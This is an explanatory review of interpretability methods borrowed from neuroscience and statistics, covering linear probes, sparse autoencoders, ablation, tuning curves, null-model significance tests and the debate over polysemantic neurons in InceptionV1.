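# Tools borrowed from other sciences to interpret neural networks, and how well they have worked

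## What it means to borrow a tool, and how to judge the result

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers, often billions of them. Engineers design the network's layout and its training procedure, and the procedure sets the numbers. A network can translate text or classify images very well while its builders have little idea how it does so. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Its mechanistic branch looks for the internal mechanisms behind a network's performance. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) judge success by whether knowing the mechanisms lets people predict what the network will do, control it or improve it.

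Interpretability researchers took many of their methods from neuroscience, signal processing, causal inference, dynamical systems and statistical physics. They borrowed some of these almost unchanged. For example, brain-imaging researchers train simple classifiers to guess what a person was looking at from the pattern of activity in a brain scan. Interpretability researchers do the same with a network's internal numbers and call the classifier a linear probe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the two methods as essentially equivalent. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on the exchange between neuroscience and machine learning, points out that in other cases machine-learning researchers reinvented a tool that neuroscientists already had.

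### Networks, features and circuits

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which is named after the brain cell but is far simpler. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common one, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector, or a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a combination of neurons in fixed proportions.

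The weights start out random. During training, the computer runs the network on examples, measures the error as a single number, the loss L, and calculates how L would change if each weight w moved slightly. Gradient descent then shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After enough repetitions, the network performs well. The loss usually measures only performance, so there is no particular reason for training to produce internal parts that a person could name.

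Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this architecture in terms that interpretability researchers have widely adopted. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token's position. This vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP layers work on each position separately and consist of ordinary neurons, typically four for every dimension of the stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

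The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, the model would behave identically. We therefore have no reason to expect a tool that inspects one coordinate at a time to work on the stream. It might work on the neurons of an MLP layer, where the axes are not arbitrary because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

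Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a network seems to represent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without firmly committing to any of them. In practice a feature is usually something like "this curve bends to the left" or "this text is in French", and researchers usually look for it as a direction in activation space. A single neuron often responds to more than one feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and the connections between them are hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

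One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. The features then interfere slightly, which does little harm if each one is rarely present. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors showed superposition in tiny networks trained on synthetic data. When they gave a two-dimensional layer five features that were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features became rare, the layer stored more of them, in directions that were not at right angles. They also wrote that it was "very unclear" how far this applies to real networks, and researchers still dispute the point.

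To learn what depends on an internal value, researchers intervene by changing that value while the network runs and measuring what changes downstream. An ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one recorded on a different input. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour.

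### What comes along with a method

A researcher who borrows a method adopts a procedure for computing something. Usually the researcher also adopts a model, which is a set of assumptions about the studied system, and a vocabulary for describing the output. People choose the procedure, but they tend to take on the model and the vocabulary without deciding to.

Sparse coding is a good example. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it in the 1990s to study natural images. Given a collection of vectors x, the procedure looks for a dictionary D and, for every x, a list of coefficients z ≥ 0 that make this sum as small as possible:

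Σ ‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z)

The first term measures the error in rebuilding x from the dictionary entries, weighted by the coefficients z. The penalty R(z) pushes most of these coefficients to zero, and λ sets how strongly. Interpretability researchers apply this method to a network's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns D and, for each x, computes z in a single step.

The computation will return a dictionary for any set of vectors, but the entries are meaningful only if the data really arise as sums of a few fixed directions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption and shows that each autoencoder design adds its own. With the common ReLU encoder, an entry can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. The TopK design keeps a fixed number of entries active on every input, which suits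 concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions. In some language models, though, the days of the week lie around a circle in two dimensions, while other properties lie along a single line. In tests, Hindupur and colleagues found that autoencoders systematically missed concepts that broke their design's assumptions.

People also call the dictionary entries features or concepts and label them, so an entry active on text about a certain bridge is called the feature for that bridge. The label fairly describes when the entry is active, but calling the entry a feature or concept implies that the network itself contains a unit of that kind. People can train a sparse autoencoder without arguing for this assumption or even noticing it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the assumption that concepts are directions as implicit.

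Other borrowed tools also came with unstated assumptions. Early studies of single artificial neurons followed the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which holds that the individual neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. But researchers then found polysemantic neurons, as neuroscientists had in brains. Ablation came with the assumption that if silencing some neurons changes a behaviour, those neurons are responsible for it. Machine-learning evidence reviewed in The Transmitter shows that this inference can attribute a function to the wrong part of a network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore advise researchers to treat the choice of object (neuron, feature, circuit or whole population) as a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

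Researchers can borrow a model from another science and state their assumptions openly, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They took their model from global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. They used a new procedure that estimates, for each token in the language model's vocabulary, which direction in the residual stream makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to produce that token now or later. They then listed the properties that a workspace should have and tested for them. They also described where the analogy fails. A transformer has no obviously separate input processors, and information passes through its layers in one direction, while the brain's workspace relies on loops.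 Readers may still disagree with how the team interprets the results.

### Networks and brains as objects of study

Most of these tools came from people who could measure only a small part of what they studied, often only once and with noise. Neural networks are much easier to study. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, listed the advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). A researcher can record every neuron on millions of inputs, without recording noise, and return the next day to the same, unchanged neurons. All the weights are known, whereas even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would leave out the strengths of the connections. There can also be far fewer neurons to study. Olah puts the human primary visual cortex at about 150 million neurons and the early visual layers of InceptionV1 at about 1,000 distinct ones. Researchers at different institutions can also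 work on the same network if its owner has published the weights. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, add that the training history is known too, including every example used in training.

Interventions show the gap most clearly. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the language model Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and "the franc" when asked which currency was used there before the euro. But it still wrote in Spanish when it continued the passage. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory in neuroscience, write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that such an experiment "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Anyone with access to a network's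 weights can repeat it exactly, as often as they like.

Controls are also easy to run. To check whether a method finds structure where there is none, a researcher can reset a network's weights to random values and run the same analysis on this null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish, notes that several controls of this kind need no retraining and at most a single run of the network. Neuroscientists can't run the equivalent control on a brain, because they can't scramble its connections while keeping its anatomy the same.

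Researchers studying neural networks lack the outside knowledge that narrows down hypotheses in biology. The workspace theory, for example, predicts that certain biological neurons carry the broadcast, that they have long axons, and that they are denser in prefrontal and other associative regions, all of which anatomists can check. In Claude, the corresponding representations spread over ordinary neurons that also carry other content, so there is no anatomical prediction to check. Dehaene and Naccache think the brain's physical constraints probably led evolution to favour dedicated cell types, and those constraints do not apply to a computer. A transformer's architecture gives few hints about what any one block does, because it repeats the same kind of block dozens of times. The known training history makes up for this only partly, since it shows what the network learned from but not what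 each part is for.

Full access does not guarantee an answer either. The Transmitter cites results showing that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully explain a network's circuits grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Networks are also redundant. If two pathways can each produce a behaviour alone, ablating either may change nothing, and several incompatible explanations may fit all the evidence, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. So an interpretability researcher has better data than a neuroscientist but fewer independent reasons to prefer one explanation over another.

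### Four verdicts on a finding

Individual findings are easier to judge than a borrowed method as a whole, because the same method can give a solid result in one case and a spurious one in another. Each finding fits one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Durable | The finding reflects something the network learned | Null models do not reproduce it; other researchers, or studies of other networks, do; interventions have the effects it predicts; later work builds on it |
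| Durable under stated conditions | The same, but only for certain networks, tasks or kinds of feature | The same evidence inside the limits, and enough tests outside them to show where the finding stops holding |
| Artifact | The method or the data produced the finding | The same analysis yields it on a system without the structure in question, or it disappears once someone corrects a fault in the analysis |
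| Undecided | The evidence does not settle the matter | Key tests are missing or conflict, or rival explanations fit equally well |

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 illustrate how much work is needed to meet the standard in the top row. Olah and colleagues offered seven lines of evidence that certain neurons respond to curves at particular orientations. Some are classic methods from visual neuroscience, such as presenting artificial curves and rotating images to see when a neuron stops responding. Others use the network's weights. The team worked out a curve-detecting algorithm from the connections, checked that later neurons used the output in the expected way, and set weights by hand to build detectors that behaved much like the originals. They also found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. The seven lines of evidence do not include a comparison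 with random weights, although the hand-built detectors are unlikely to work by chance.

False confidence differs from an artifact in that the measurement is correct but the claim made from it is too strong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of each, from a small experiment that ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random weights, which cannot have learned anything about sentiment. Many of the model's internal quantities still correlated with whether a review was positive. These correlations are artifacts of testing many quantities at once and, according to the paper, would probably not survive the standard statistical correction. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. That result may be correct, since even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives, but concluding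 from it that the network computes sentiment would be false confidence.

An artifact has to be discarded, while a case of false confidence needs a weaker claim or a further experiment. Hu and colleagues describe several situations where claims tend to go further than the evidence supports. Decoding a property from activations shows that the information is present, but not whether the system uses it. In human vision, for example, researchers can decode an object's category from many brain areas, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. Interventions can also mislead. Silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch immediately disrupts its song, which seems to prove that the region is needed for singing. After permanent damage to the same region, however, the bird recovers. The immediate effect was real, but part of it came from the disturbance to other circuits downstream.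 A verdict therefore depends on how strong the claim is. The claim that silencing this region disrupts song is durable, but the stronger claim that song depends on the region is not.

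## Checking a borrowed tool on systems with a known answer

When a method gives an answer about a trained network, researchers usually have nothing to compare it with. They can first test the method on a system whose workings they already know, to see whether it recovers them, and on a null model, where it should find nothing. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other, so it is worth running both.

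### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran the standard analyses of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a computer chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. An earlier project had photographed the silicon, traced the connections among 3,510 transistors and built a simulation accurate enough to run real games. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as three behaviours of an animal. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them, so the recordings cover only the first ten seconds of each.

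Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, then moves numbers between small stores called registers or sends them to an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how much of this account the analyses would recover.

The lesion study forced one transistor at a time permanently on and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of three games. The change had no effect for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two for 200, and stopped only one for 186. No transistor is specialised for a game, although the usual logic of lesion studies would label some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Each transistor does a small job in a circuit such as an adder, and a lesion stops a game only if that game's start-up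 code needs the job. Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall in the program held in memory, which the lesions did not change. The lesion effects were real, so the mistaken label is a case of false confidence, not an artifact.

The other analyses gave results that looked much like published findings about brains.

| Analysis | Result on the chip | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is one physical type; the groups reflect the surrounding circuitry |
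| Tuning curves: activity against the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong tuning | The five displayed examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Very weak between pairs, strong across the whole group | The chip's parts interact in simple ways that these statistics do not reveal |
| Average activity of each region | Rhythms that differ by region | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
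| Granger causality: whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Registers influence the accumulator, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not influence the registers | The first is right and the second is wrong |
| Matrix factorisation: rebuilding all activity from six patterns | Patterns that follow the clock and the read–write signal | Both signals exist, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

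Some of these results are correct, which makes the failure more instructive. The factorisation found real internal signals, but its output did not show which of them mattered to the computation. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and researchers often make the same kind of choice when they study neural networks.

It is unclear how far this carries over to other systems. Jonas and Kording grant that brains are noisier than chips, that neurons have far more inputs than transistors, and that evolution does not work like a small design team. They still see little reason to expect the methods to do better on brains. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises a different doubt, because a chip has a neat hierarchy of modules and nobody knows whether the brain has one. If a method misses the hierarchy in a chip,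 that failure might matter little on a system without one.

The experiment was also crude in a way that researchers could fix. Running a whole game uses most of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording write that they could have learned more from the lesions if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known to look for them. Unlike the 6502, a neural network stores what it has learned about a task in its weights, so an ablation could in principle find a part that serves one task. No lesion could have found such a part in the 6502. The lessons about tuning curves and decodable signals do not depend on this difference.

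### Networks built around a known algorithm

A closer test for interpretability tools is a transformer built to carry out a known program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short, readable programs into transformer weights. Operations on a single position become MLP layers, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads. One example program calculates, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. In the compiled network, an MLP layer marks each x with a 1 in one dimension of the residual stream, and an attention head then averages the marks and writes the result to another dimension. The remaining 12 dimensions hold the input. A tool that works should find these two steps and nothing else. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 such programs with their compiled networks.

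But compiled networks do not look like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and every variable has its own dimensions, so there is no superposition. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained ordinary transformers to implement known circuits. During training, they copied an internal value from the network's run on one input into its run on another, did the same at the matching point of the known algorithm, and penalised the network if the two outputs differed. They also swapped values outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. Without this second penalty, parts outside the circuit could still influence the output even if the parts inside it behaved as intended.

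The collection has 86 networks, and Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare five methods for finding circuits automatically. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), whereas earlier work had left unclear which was better. Edge attribution patching, a faster method based on gradients, did poorly in its plain form, but a version with better gradient estimates rivalled ACDC.

Even these networks are easier to analyse than natural ones. Each performs a single task and so has too few features to show superposition, which is why Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on them. The training should also remove backup pathways, because a backup would preserve the output when a swap ought to change it.

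*Pando* (2026) applies this kind of check to language models. The researchers fine-tuned models to make yes-or-no decisions according to a decision tree. They then tested whether an agent with an interpretability tool could predict a model's decisions on new inputs better than an agent that saw only the model's behaviour. They trained the rule into the weights rather than putting it in the prompt, where a tool could simply read it. *Pando* argues that methods that struggle in such a favourable setting are unlikely to work in real audits. That is reasonable if the test model meets the method's assumptions, but a sparse autoencoder that failed on a network with a handful of features might still work on one with millions.

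### The dead salmon and the edge detector

The best-known test on a system with nothing to find comes from brain imaging. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They compared the signal during photographs and rest in each of 8,064 small cubes of tissue, or voxels. Sixteen voxels differed at p < 0.001, including a cluster in the brain cavity. With 8,064 tests at that threshold, chance alone should produce about eight. The team then applied two standard corrections for multiple tests. One limits the probability of any false positive in the whole scan, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the results. No voxels remained significant under either correction,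 even with both limits relaxed to 25%.

All the major software packages included the corrections, but researchers did not always use them. In the full paper, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant studies in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had corrected their results, as had 9 of 42 at one conference poster session. The salmon result is evidence against uncorrected statistics, not against brain scanning as such. However, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) warn in *Go Figure* that the strict thresholds used in correction hide real but weaker effects, and they recommend showing these faintly next to the significant ones.

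Something similar happened in interpretability with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter most to an image classifier's decision. Researchers often judged the maps by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

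Plain gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects the output, passed both tests, as did GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the maps were compared by eye or by correlation. The bird in the picture stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the correlation between the old and new maps, with signs included, fell to zero almost immediately.

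Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They traced part of the resemblance to architecture. In a simple convolutional network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes at edges whatever the weights are. People had taken the outlines of objects in saliency maps as evidence of what a network had learned. Other researchers have since obtained plausible results by applying sparse autoencoders, and methods that match networks to proposed algorithms, to random networks.

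### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first posted in December 2025 and later revised, turns such comparisons into a general test:

1. Choose a score for the finding, such as a probe's accuracy or how well a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour.
2. Run the method on the trained network and record the observed score.
3. Build B null models that keep the architecture but destroy the computation in question, for example by drawing new random weights.
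4. Run the whole method again on each null model, including any training of probes, and record the B null scores.
5. Calculate p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the observed score) / (B + 1).

The added 1 counts the observed score as one more draw from the null models, which is what it would be if training had made no difference. This keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any B. The smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.048 for B = 20 and 0.0099 for B = 100. To reach p < 0.05, the trained network must therefore score higher than all 20 null models when B = 20, but up to four null models can score higher than it when B = 100. With the simplest correction for testing 12 layers, at least one layer needs p below about 0.0042, which requires at least 239 null models.

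The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, each with B = 100. For sentiment, a linear probe was given the average activations in each layer of BERT, an older language model, and predicted whether a film review was positive, using 1,000 sentences as data. The probe did much better than random guessing at every layer, but at no layer did its accuracy differ significantly from that on the randomly reinitialised networks. Its accuracy is therefore poor evidence that BERT computes anything about sentiment. The result doesn't rule that out, however, since the gap between BERT and the reinitialised networks widened in later layers.

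For parts of speech, probes labelled each word in 500 sentences as a noun, verb and so on. Only probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The other layers still contain the information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings (the vectors the network starts from) and remains after passing through random layers. Random guessing is too weak a baseline here because a probe can beat it using only information that was already in the embeddings.

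The third task used place names and Pythia-160m, a small language model. Probes predicted latitude and longitude and were scored by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions explain. This time the null models kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained network and the null models differed by about 25 standard deviations. The trained layers do add some information about geography, but most of what the probe could read was already in the embeddings.

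### Which null model to use

The place-name example shows that the meaning of a significant result depends on the choice of null. If the embeddings in the null had also been random, the test would have attributed to the layers what the embeddings had learned.

| Null model | What it preserves | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Architecture and inputs | Training contributed something |
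| Random layers, trained embeddings | Also what the network learned about single tokens | Training the layers contributed something |
| Partially trained network | Everything learned up to that point | Later training contributed something |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The result depends on the real labels |
| Randomly rotated activations | Everything a linear probe can use | The result depends on particular axes, such as single neurons |
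| Networks trained on other tasks | The general effects of training | The result is specific to this task |

A network with random weights still transforms its input, and a method may describe that transformation correctly. This objection applies to every null that uses random weights, and Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raised it against the saliency tests in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so if a trained and a random network both respond to its pixels, a good method should give similar maps for both.

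Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps for trained and random networks had to differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, but only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted just the espresso in the trained network and both objects in the random one. Their evidence is mostly example maps compared by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned about. But the logic is sound, and Adebayo and colleagues had also noted that random networks have non-trivial representations. A finding that appears equally in random networks is not evidence of learning, but that alone does not prove the method wrong.

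A null can also be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve equations from physics, whose internal quantities vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values across the grid destroys this smoothness, so every smooth concept beats the null, even one that an untrained network would compute. The study instead compares each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations.

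Shuffling can be the harder test in other cases. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examines directions in a language model that supposedly carry the identity of a cued answer option. One null is a random direction with the same statistics as typical activations. The other, which proved stricter, shuffles the option labels and repeats the entire fitting procedure. Shuffling the labels removes only the information in question, whereas shuffling in the physics case also removed the smoothness.

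Even large and consistent effects need these checks. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) screened 141 hypotheses about networks trained on biological data. At least 15 had large positive effects that disappeared under strict null controls. One had improved predictions in all 24 comparisons but did not survive the controls in any of the six groups of data.

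### Four ways an explanation can fail

Random networks expose only some errors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four kinds of failure:

- Estimation error: the result varies with the random seed, the data or the settings, or the analysis lacks a needed correction. The salmon belongs here.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly, as when a method looks for single directions and the concept lies on a curve.
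- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: the measured quantity is not the one the claim is about, which leads to false confidence.

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and null models catch much of the mismatch. The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest problem. To define it, the paper treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network that has to answer a set of questions, such as what the output would be if a certain activation were zero. The average error of an explanation e is

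L(e) = E_q[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

where E_q is the average over the questions q, and D measures how far apart two answers are. The task is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted explanations minimises L, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore.

A network with two internal units can violate this condition. The input X is 0 or 1, units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a candidate circuit, a researcher sets every unit outside it to zero and checks that the output still equals X. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between {A} and {B}, which more data from the same test can't break.

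A different intervention separates the candidates. Suppose X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1. The real network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it ignores A. {A} fails in the same way when the researcher changes B. Only {A, B} predicts the output correctly in every test. Adding tests can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. A comparison with random networks would not have helped either, since {A} and {B} both reproduce the output perfectly when neither A nor B is changed.

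## Recording from single neurons

Electrophysiologists study a brain cell by placing a fine electrode next to it and counting its electrical pulses, or spikes. To study vision, they might show an animal a bright bar at 0°, then at 20°, 40° and so on. They repeat each angle many times because the responses are noisy, then plot the average number of spikes per second against the angle to get the cell's tuning curve. The angle at the curve's peak is the preferred stimulus, and researchers usually name the cell after it. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out much of what we know about the visual cortex this way, starting with cats in the late 1950s.

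A tuning curve covers only the stimuli the experimenter thought to vary. If researchers test a cell with only bars, they will conclude that it prefers some bar, even if a face would have made it fire more. The curve also leaves out what other cells do with the cell's spikes. The brightness-tuned transistors in the microprocessor Jonas and Kording studied illustrate this second problem.

### Tuning curves for artificial neurons

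Interpretability researchers replaced the bars with whole datasets. They run a network on a large collection of images or texts, record one neuron's activation on each, and look at the twenty or so examples with the highest values. They then label the neuron with whatever these examples have in common. In a variant called feature visualisation, a program starts from a noisy image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, producing a synthetic preferred stimulus. Language models can also label neurons. In a 2023 project at OpenAI, one model took the texts that most activated a neuron and generated a short explanation. A model then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other texts, and the explanation's score depended on how well the predictions matched the real activations.

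Researchers also borrowed the selectivity index, which turns a tuning curve into a single number:

S = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. S is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and a neuron averages 6 on buses and 2 on each of the other nine. Its selectivity S is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. Another neuron averages 6 on cats, 6 on cars and 0 on the other eight classes. Its μ_rest is 6/9, about 0.67, so its S is 0.8. The neuron that responds to two unrelated classes gets the higher score, so a high S does not mean that a neuron has one meaning.

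The formula also assumes that activations are never negative. That is true of firing rates and ReLU neurons, but not of neurons in most recent language models.

### Selectivity, importance and the choice of data

In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective neurons matter more to a network. They calculated the selectivity index of neurons in image classifiers, ablated the neurons and measured how much performance fell. Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. Hu and colleagues recount a similar, earlier finding from neuroscience, in which researchers recording from the prefrontal cortex could still decode what task an animal was doing after they had excluded every individually selective cell. By then many neuroscientists had moved from asking what single cells respond to, to asking what large populations of cells represent together.

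David Bau and colleagues got more encouraging results between 2017 and 2020. They used images in which people had marked every pixel belonging to a lamp, a tree and so on. For each neuron and concept, they compared the area where the neuron was strongly active with the area where the concept appeared, and divided the overlap by the total area the two covered. If the ratio was high, they labelled the neuron with that concept. They also rotated the layer's axes, which preserves all the information but mixes the neurons. Far fewer of the new axes matched a concept, so the labels reflected something specific to the neurons. In later work, the team switched off labelled neurons in a network that generates pictures, and found that switching off the "tree" neurons produced scenes with fewer trees.

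These results are compatible. Morcos's team tested whether a neuron's selectivity predicts its importance to performance, while Bau's tested whether particular neurons affect the content named in their labels. A neuron can matter a great deal for trees yet barely affect a classifier's average accuracy over hundreds of classes.

Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a more serious problem in 2021. They collected the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, separately for each of several datasets. Within one dataset, the top sentences often shared an obvious theme, so the neuron appeared to encode a simple concept. In another dataset, the same neuron's top sentences had a different theme. The team attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of English. They saw the same effect for combinations of neurons.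 The themes in the top sentences were real, but they did not justify confident conclusions about what the neuron encoded.

### Why the field left neurons

Polysemantic neurons were a bigger problem for the method than any of these studies. Researchers could list the preferred stimuli of InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron but could not give it a useful name. Superposition would make this problem worse, because a network with fewer neurons than features could combine unrelated features in many almost equally good ways, and the combination in any one neuron would be close to arbitrary. On this view, researchers have to separate the features before they can study them, and from 2023 many used sparse autoencoders to do so.

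In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) list two more reasons for the move. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and some computations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to involve many neurons at once.

The results from language models were also discouraging. In 2023 a rater at Anthropic gave neurons in a small one-layer model interpretability scores out of 14, and the median score was 0. The OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reported neurons in middle layers that seemed dedicated to a single higher-level feature. The study looked for more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It also found that early layers represented many features in superposition, through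 combinations of neurons.

Researchers also tended to treat polysemantic neurons as proof of superposition, although neurons can be polysemantic without it. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, a layer's features are at right angles to one another but do not line up with the neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons might store one feature in the direction (1, 1) and another in (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, but the layer has no more features than neurons and the features do not interfere. In the second, the network does not store its features as directions, and in the third, its representations do not break down into features at all.

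### The cat-and-car neuron again

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who had made the cat-and-car neuron famous, withdrew that reading of it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay for the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that the architecture overloaded the later layers while weak tools made them look even more muddled.

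*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese trade-press account, describes the new evidence on this neuron. Older feature visualisation maximised activation. InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the synthetic pictures. Cammarata's team constrained the procedure to stay close to the way real images activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppresses it most. They found that the neuron responds to V shapes, including foxes' pointed faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat, and that round shapes suppress it.

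The main published example of superposition in a circuit has also been reinterpreted. *Zoom In* had shown a car feature apparently spreading into a group of dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there for later layers to recover. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads out that combination. 高 reports that the "dog" neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera, and that they feed both car and dog circuits in later layers.

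Cammarata also trained versions of the network with the same size and training data but a better architecture. In these, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Small ones had, for example, a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. In the harshest test that 高 describes, the team cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, these ten should have responded to jumbles of unrelated things. Instead, each covered a broader but coherent category, and one replaced ten earlier curve detectors.

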